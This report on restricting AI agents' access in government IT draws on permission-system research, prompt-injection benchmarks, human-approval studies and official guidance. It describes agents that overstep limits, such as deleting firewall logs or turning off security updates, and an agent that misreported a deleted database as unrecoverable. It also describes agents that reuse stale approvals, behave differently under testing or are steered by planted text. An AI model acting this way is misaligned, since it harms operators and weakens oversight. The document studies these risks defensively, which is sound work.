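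Snapshots let an administrator undo an installation even if nobody knows exactly what it changed. Restoring one also discards everything written to the disk since it was taken, so the agency should keep its records on a separate disk from the operating system. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) notes that a rollback may bring back vulnerabilities, which is certain to happen if it removes a security patch. Restoring or deleting snapshots should require a credential that the agent never has. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because one token could delete both.

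The logs go to another machine, where the agent's account can't write or delete anything. The five-nation guidance recommends this and adds that organisations should hold any request to delete logs until a person reviews it.

A log can also lose entries without anyone tampering with it. When two processes wrote to Jing's log at once, 9.66% of the records were lost, and with eight processes the loss was 31.32%. Letting only one process write at a time stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. The agency will have up to 150 servers reporting in one stage, so it should test for this. It can also count the results in the log, since 800 installations should produce 800 results.

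### Forty approvals a month

Some installations won't fit the rules. For example, a server's disk may be too full for a snapshot, or the payroll system may be unable to restart this week. If 5% of the 800 installations need a person's decision, staff will handle 40 approvals a month, or about two each working day. If the agent instead had a root shell, ran ten commands for each installation and needed approval for every command, they would handle 8,000 a month.

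People often approve permission prompts out of habit. Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 97% of them. It also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and partway through each session replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

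Two prompts a day would avoid that decline, but even the fresher testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. The agency's administrators might do better because they know their servers, whereas the testers were working on someone else's project. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why automatic review was replacing manual approval as the default on several Claude Code plans. Even so, the agency shouldn't assume that a person will catch most bad requests.

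Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Many of those users probably just wanted a different plan and weren't reacting to danger, but the difference suggests that people read a plan more closely than a command. An approval request at the agency could therefore describe the whole decision, such as "install patch 3 on the payroll server without a snapshot, because its disk is full". The service should write that description from its own records, because text planted in a web page could influence one written by the agent.

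An automatic reviewer can screen the requests first. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it missed. The reviewer is still a model, though, and Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Approvals need limits too. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of an agent's attempts to reuse an old approval. When each approval worked only once, the system blocked every attempt. The five-nation guidance says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

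### A malicious package that someone has approved

None of this reliably stops a malicious package once it is on the approved list. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41651* (2026), installing a package as root can include running the scripts inside it. If an attacker has altered the package at its source, the agency's service will run the attacker's code as root on every server. The hash check won't catch the change, because it confirms only that the file is the one someone approved.

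The staged rollout helps if the package does something harmful within the first few days, but a package that does nothing for two weeks will reach all 200 servers. The agency can first install each package on an isolated test server and look for new accounts, scheduled jobs and outgoing connections. It can require two people to add anything to the list, and its firewalls can block servers from contacting unknown addresses. These measures make an attack harder but don't rule it out. Human administrators who install patches by hand face the same danger.

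| What goes wrong | Agent with a root shell on 200 servers | Agent that can only send requests |
|---|---|---|
| An insider asks it to delete logs | Local logs on all 200 servers | Nothing |
| Planted text steers it | Any file on all 200 servers | Approved patches arrive in a bad order, or not at all |
| Someone steals its credential | Root until an administrator notices | At most, approved installations for 30 minutes |
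| An approved patch is faulty | Up to 200 servers | Five servers, if the fault shows in the first stage |
| An approved package is malicious | Up to 200 servers | Up to 200 servers, if it waits |
| The privileged service has a serious flaw | Does not apply | Up to 200 servers |

The narrow design limits the possible damage most when the agent causes the problem. In the last two rows, the danger comes from the package or the service, so the agency has to address it there.

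### Permission systems outside the model

Researchers have built more general systems that use ordinary code to check an agent's tool calls, whatever the model outputs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of these systems should measure wrongly refused requests and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. Several recent tests report some of these drawbacks.

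*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework modelled partly on SELinux. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent records which information passes from one tool to the next. One policy blocks a sensitive write if unfiltered information from outside came earlier in the chain of tool calls.

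A patching agent that read a vendor's web page and then tried to install the patch would trigger this policy, even if the page was harmless. The insider's request to delete logs would not trigger any of the four policies that Ji and colleagues tested, because those start from a tool, a database or an untrusted agent, and the insider is a user. SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches, so the agency would have to add a rule against deleting logs. SEAgent can also ask the user about an action, but a user who hastily answers "always allow this pattern" makes the approval permanent.

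*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes AgentSandbox, which limits the data an agent can access. A long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it starts a temporary agent that receives only the data the task needs and ends with the task. A filter with fixed rules checks messages to and from outside services. Data selection relies on prompts that AgentSandbox adjusts over time, so only some of the enforcement is independent of a model.

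Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Two other systems tested on AgentDojo have stricter rules. *SPA* (2026) has the agent plan first, then rejects a plan that would feed untrusted output into a more trusted tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) checks tool calls away from the agent's machine and, in its banking test, allowed payments only to known recipients. The table gives each result without the protection, then with it:

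| System | Successful attacks | Ordinary work completed |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 39.14%, then 0% | 72.97%, then 68.29% |
| AgentSandbox | About 44%, then 4.34% | 83.81%, then 82.00% |
| Jing's system, on its own benchmark | 98.3%, then 7.7% | 100%, then 88.9% |
| *SPA*'s information-flow check | About 0.4%, then 0% | 53.0%, then 29.0% |
| *aiAuthZ* | 0%, then 0% | 100%, then 80% |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used as a ranking. SEAgent's second column gives its average rate of correct tool calls on another benchmark, API-Bank, so it doesn't show how much ordinary AgentDojo work the same policies would have blocked. That average also includes the module that carries information between requests. With the module on, correctness in tasks that needed two tools fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. In a separate test without it, SEAgent wrongly blocked between 0% and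 5.13% of harmless tasks, depending on how many tools they used. In the two tasks it blocked, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment.

The AgentSandbox paper gives the undefended attack rate as 58.84% in its text, but the figures in its table average about 44%. The higher figure matches the share of tasks the undefended agent completed while under attack. The improvement is large with either figure, but the main test used a single style of attack on a GPT-4o model from August 2024.

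Newer models resist that style much better. In the *aiAuthZ* test, two 2026 models blocked the standard attack without the rules. Adding the rules therefore prevented no further attacks, and it led to the refusal of a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The test had only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks in each condition, and an attacker could try other wording, so it doesn't show that models no longer need such rules. *SPA*'s check removed the last four successful attacks in 949 runs, but it also cut completed tasks by nearly half.

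Jing's result depended heavily on an ordinary operating-system sandbox, which reduced successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. That 7.7% comes from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks on the real sandbox, 7.6% of those whose outcome could be judged took effect, but they were not the same attacks that succeeded in the model. One deleted a file outside the workspace because the sandbox protected against deletions on only one disk. Jing's complete system also refused six of 54 harmless tasks. At that rate, the agency would have about 89 exceptions a month instead of 40.

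The choice of rules seems to matter more than the choice of program to enforce them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared two permission systems on AgentDojo. Both reduced successful attacks to zero, and agents completed similar shares of the work under each. None of these tests had an agent patch real servers, so they are better evidence for the general approach than for the results the agency would get.

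### Work that nobody can list in advance

Patching suits a narrow service because the agency knows every acceptable request beforehand. Christodorescu and colleagues note that other tasks can change with the user's next message. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* gives the example of an agent repairing a failing online service. The agent may try to change the network, add computing resources, replace credentials, return to an earlier version and export logs. Any of these could do damage, such as exposing a private service, exceeding the budget or leaking personal information.

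The agency can still separate investigation from repair by having the agent investigate under an account that can read widely but change nothing, then request a specific repair. The privileged service might accept a few more kinds of request, such as restarting a named program or restoring its last approved settings, each with its own checks. Anything else goes to a person, who can approve it for one use.

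Someone has to write and test each new request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar burden with sandboxes, where each new capability needs configuring. A busy team may be tempted to add one general request, such as "run this script as root", which would give the agent its root shell back. The monthly exceptions are a better guide to what to add. If 12 of the 40 exceptions are restarts of the same print service, the agency can add a request that only restarts that service.

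## What do governments advise or require?

The US government appears to have no binding rule on how much access an AI agent may have to a federal computer. Its older security rules still cover every program on its systems, and an agency could easily break one of those rules by giving an agent root access to 200 servers. Most of what governments have published about agents is advice, which organisations can ignore without penalty. China has gone further with one product, OpenClaw, but news reports differ on whether the Chinese notices amount to a ban.

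### Least privilege as a federal requirement

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, maintains a catalogue of security measures, or controls, called SP 800-53. Control AC-6, least privilege, requires organisations to limit users, and "processes acting on behalf of users", to the access they need for their assigned tasks. An agent is such a process, so AC-6 covers it even though NIST wrote the control with other software in mind.

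The catalogue is binding on federal agencies only because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and the mandatory standards that go with it require them to use it. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact, depending on how much harm a breach could do, and adopts the list of controls for that rating. AC-6 is only on the moderate and high lists. The agency can drop or change a control if it records why, and a senior official has to accept the remaining risk before the system goes live.

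The government mostly enforces these rules internally. Each agency's inspector general arranges a yearly security review, and the official who authorised a system can withdraw the authorisation, but agencies don't pay fines. National security systems, which include many military and intelligence systems, follow separate rules that draw on the same catalogue.

AC-6 gives agencies wide discretion because they decide what the task is. If an agent's task is to install four named patches, a root shell is plainly more than it needs. If the task is to keep the servers running, an official could argue that root is necessary, and an inspector would have trouble proving otherwise.

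An optional extension, AC-6(8), addresses the confused deputy problem by preventing chosen software from running with more privileges than the person using it. None of the three lists includes it. The extension would have stopped the insider who had a patching agent delete firewall logs, but it would also have stopped that person from using the agent to install patches.

### When agencies and contractors must report an incident

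An agent's action can be a reportable incident even without an attacker. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) reproduces the legal definition of an incident, which covers violations of "security policies" as well as threats to a system or its data "without lawful authority". An agent that deleted audit logs against its agency's policy would meet this definition.

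| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal civilian agencies | An incident that may have compromised a federal system | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | One hour after the agency's central security or IT team identifies it |
| Federal agencies | A major incident, such as one likely to harm national security or public confidence | Congress | Seven days after the agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that it happened |
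| Defence contractors | An incident affecting protected defence information or the contractor's systems that hold it | The Defense Department | 72 hours after discovery |

The one-hour limit comes from CISA's notification guidelines and the seven-day limit from the 2014 Act. The 72-hour limit is in a standard clause of defence contracts, long numbered DFARS 252.204-7012. The same clause requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems for at least 90 days and to follow another NIST publication, SP 800-171, which also requires least privilege. A contractor that breaks the clause can lose the contract. If it knowingly made false claims about its compliance to get paid, the government can also sue for damages.

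Each of these deadlines starts when somebody notices or confirms the incident, so an unmonitored agent can run for months without anyone missing a deadline. The contractor clause also mainly covers contractors' own systems. It is less clear how it would apply to a contractor's agent on a Pentagon system, such as the one WIRED's sources alleged was on NIPRNet. Other contract terms or the department's own reporting rules might cover that case.

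In *Key Practices* (October 2026), NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) defined a further category, the "SI control incident", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator set. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 presidential order requires federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

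The three agencies treat text planted by an outsider as an instruction, so damage from prompt injection is not primarily a control incident. This distinguishes an agent that oversteps on its own from one that an outsider directs. In an emergency, though, the operator may not know which has happened and has to cancel the agent's credentials either way.

A control incident may also fall outside the legal definition. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment has not necessarily endangered a computer system, so the mandatory deadlines might not apply. *Key Practices* includes notifying the government, but all ten of its practices are voluntary. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though NIST and its partners say they "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents.

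One of the practices is for organisations to design their controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption is more pessimistic than those in older security advice about ordinary software, and Anthropic's Siren results support it.

### NIST's unfinished controls for agents

NIST has not yet published controls specific to agents, but it is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists one planned overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. The most recent draft on the page is an outline from January that covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down.

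In that outline, NIST (2026) put agents in the last of five planned volumes and expected to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. It planned to release drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026. The October page mentions neither draft, so the work on agents may be late as well.

The outline gives some idea of how NIST might treat least privilege. It leaves the requirement in AC-6 unchanged and adds a note that organisations should set minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". A similar note for agents could settle questions such as whether an agent may share an employee's account. That note might not be binding, though, because NIST describes the controls in the predictive overlay as something organisations adapt and apply as needed.

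### The five-nation guidance

The most detailed official advice on agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which CISA (2026) and its partners released on 1 May. CISA and the NSA in the United States wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is addressed to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, but it is not binding, and no regulator checks whether they follow it.

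The version from the Australian Signals Directorate sorts the risks into five classes:

| Class of risk | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone takes over its identity. | A purchasing agent can reach finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that it uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. |
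| Design and configuration | The system checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly. | A customer-support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component. |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it. | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts. |
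| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools. | Agents keep passing an unclear task to one another until the system runs short of resources, then accept each other's false outputs. |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action. | Several agents handle a payment that turns out to be wrong, and their scattered logs don't show where the error began. |

The classes overlap. The agencies put the patching agent that deletes firewall logs under behaviour, but they explain the deletion by the agent's permissions, so the example would fit the first class just as well. An administrator can take away the agent's right to delete logs, even without being able to fix the behaviour of a model that another company trained.

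The agencies' main advice is never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Giving an agent root access on a live server clearly goes against this advice, though giving it root inside a disposable virtual machine with no private data probably doesn't.

#### Identity and privileges

Each agent should have its own identity and cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a register of its agents, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Separate identities rule out the common practices of running an agent under an employee's account and reusing an old service account. They would also let people reading the logs tell an agent's commands from its owner's.

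For privileged actions, the agencies recommend that the system issue credentials only when the agent needs them and recheck identity and permission at each request. An agent should not be able to change its own privileges. Versions of OpenClaw before 2026.4.20 did not meet this standard.

#### Logs and approval

The agencies advise organisations to keep agents from writing to the logs and to use several independent monitoring systems to compare what an agent reports with what the system recorded. An agent's report can be wrong, as when the Replit agent said the deleted database could not be recovered. The agencies concede that full logging is difficult because agents produce huge amounts of repetitive text.

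The agencies advise having a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest approval by several agents. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, and planted text that misleads one may mislead the rest. Elsewhere, the agencies warn that a single compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms".

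The guidance contains more than 100 recommendations and doesn't rank them. A large defence department might be able to require every agent to prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, but a town council with two IT staff can't. The council would do better to start with separate accounts, minimal permissions and logs stored on another machine, none of which requires technology made for agents.

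### CISA's guidance on attackers' agents

On 30 November 2026, CISA issued *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance is about agents that attackers run, rather than an organisation's own agents. Eddy (2026) covered it on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

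An agentic offensive framework is software that uses AI agents to automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA names five, including ARTEX and HexStrike, and reports it has responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The attackers' techniques and the weaknesses they exploit are familiar, but they work faster and reach more targets.

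The alert never mentions an agency's own agents, though some of its advice would restrict them anyway:

| CISA's advice | Against attackers' agents | For an agency's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum permissions for accounts, roles and processes | An intruder gains less from each account. | The agent's account can do less damage. |
| Boundaries within the network | An intruder reaches fewer machines. | So does the agent, unless its credentials cross the boundaries. |
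| Logs on a separate, protected platform | An intruder can't easily erase the evidence. | The agent can't either. |
| Prompt patching, stronger logins and fewer machines exposed to the internet | An intruder has fewer ways in. | Little help, because an employee has already let the agent in. |
| Containment actions approved in advance | Staff can cut off an intruder quickly. | Staff can stop the agent quickly, if the plan covers it. |

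Advance approval matters because attackers move quickly. If a night-shift engineer has to find a director before disconnecting a server, an attacker's agent may already have moved to other machines. CISA also advises organisations to test these actions beforehand. An agency could include its own agents in the same tests, since an agent may report that a task has stopped when it hasn't.

CISA also recommends watching for large bursts of activity and for security tools that have stopped working. An agency's own agents can produce similar bursts, so defenders could use the register of agents described in the five-nation guidance to check whether an unusually busy account belongs to a known agent. They would still have to check what the agent was doing, because an attacker might have taken it over.

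The alert is also advice, but it refers readers to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, a directive on which security updates to install first. Federal civilian agencies must follow such directives, which are optional for state governments and private companies. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that on 1 December, a day after the alert, the FBI's director promoted the bureau's own six-step plan for resisting such attacks.

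### How countries responded to OpenClaw

China's response to OpenClaw was the strictest reported, but it is hard to verify. On 11 March, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) described notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, citing unnamed people familiar with them. Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (Parashuraman, 2026).

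In China, most recipients of official notices apparently got a warning against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees faced a ban that also covered personal phones on their employer's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Tom's Hardware's later article, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, reports a ban in its headline but describes a warning in its text.

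In South Korea, the reported restrictions on OpenClaw came from companies, not the government. Financial News (2026) reported that three large internet companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, restricted it for their own staff. A headline such as Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* can easily give the impression that the South Korean government imposed the restrictions.

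| Who acted | Whom it covers | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities, according to Bloomberg's sources | Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks | A warning not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several recipients had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. |
| Chinese authorities or state employers, according to the same sources | Certain employees of state-run banks and some agencies | A ban on installing it on office computers, and on personal phones that use the company's network |
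| China's industry ministry | Users of OpenClaw | Configuration advice, including reviews of what is exposed to the internet and stronger login checks |
| China's central bank | The financial sector | A separate warning about AI |
| Naver, Kakao and Danggeun | Their own employees | Company restrictions, which at Kakao cover the internal network and work devices |

South Korea's National Intelligence Service also plans to extend its AI safety evaluations from language models to agents, according to 방 (2026), in *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축*. The plan covers agents in general and does not restrict OpenClaw. The five nations' May guidance likewise covers agents as a class and bans no product.

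A ban on one program is easy to check, because an administrator can search the office computers for it, and it works even if employees don't understand the settings. But it doesn't cover other agents, and an employee who switches from OpenClaw to Nanobot may give the new program the same access. Configuration advice applies more widely, but it depends on each user following it, and OpenClaw runs without a sandbox or approval prompts by default.

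### The low-risk limit and governments' own plans

The agencies' limit to low-risk tasks is in tension with what their own governments are doing. The five-nation guidance opens by noting that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to speed up their use of AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made agents for battle management one of its seven leading projects. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, endorsed the low-risk limit four months later.

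CISA mainly advises organisations to introduce AI agents gradually. When it released the guidance, Acting Director Nick Andersen said the agency "is committed to supporting the U.S.'s adoption of AI", CDO Magazine reported. The magazine summarised the advice as starting with low-risk, non-sensitive uses while expanding adoption. The guidance's conclusion likewise recommends "beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks". It also advises organisations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency until standards mature.

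This answers only part of the objection. The introduction to the guidance gives no end date for the limit, and the agencies provide no test for when an agent can be given riskier work. They recommend "continuous evaluation" to decide when to widen an agent's access, but they also warn that current evaluations can miss important problems and that agents may behave differently during testing. Officials could therefore claim to be following the guidance whether they expand an agent's role or refuse to.

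The conflict is smaller if a task's risk depends on the agent's access as well as the subject of the work. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that standard, patching 200 servers through a root shell is very risky. Patching them through a service that accepts only approved packages, in stages and with snapshots, is much less risky, though perhaps still not low-risk. The agencies also suggest simply dropping some low-value tasks instead of automating them.

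Narrow access doesn't help much when the authorised action is dangerous. An agent that helps direct a battle or amends the only official record of who owns a piece of land can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. In such cases the agencies' advice conflicts with plans like the Pentagon's, but the advice isn't binding, so the Pentagon can go ahead without resolving the conflict.
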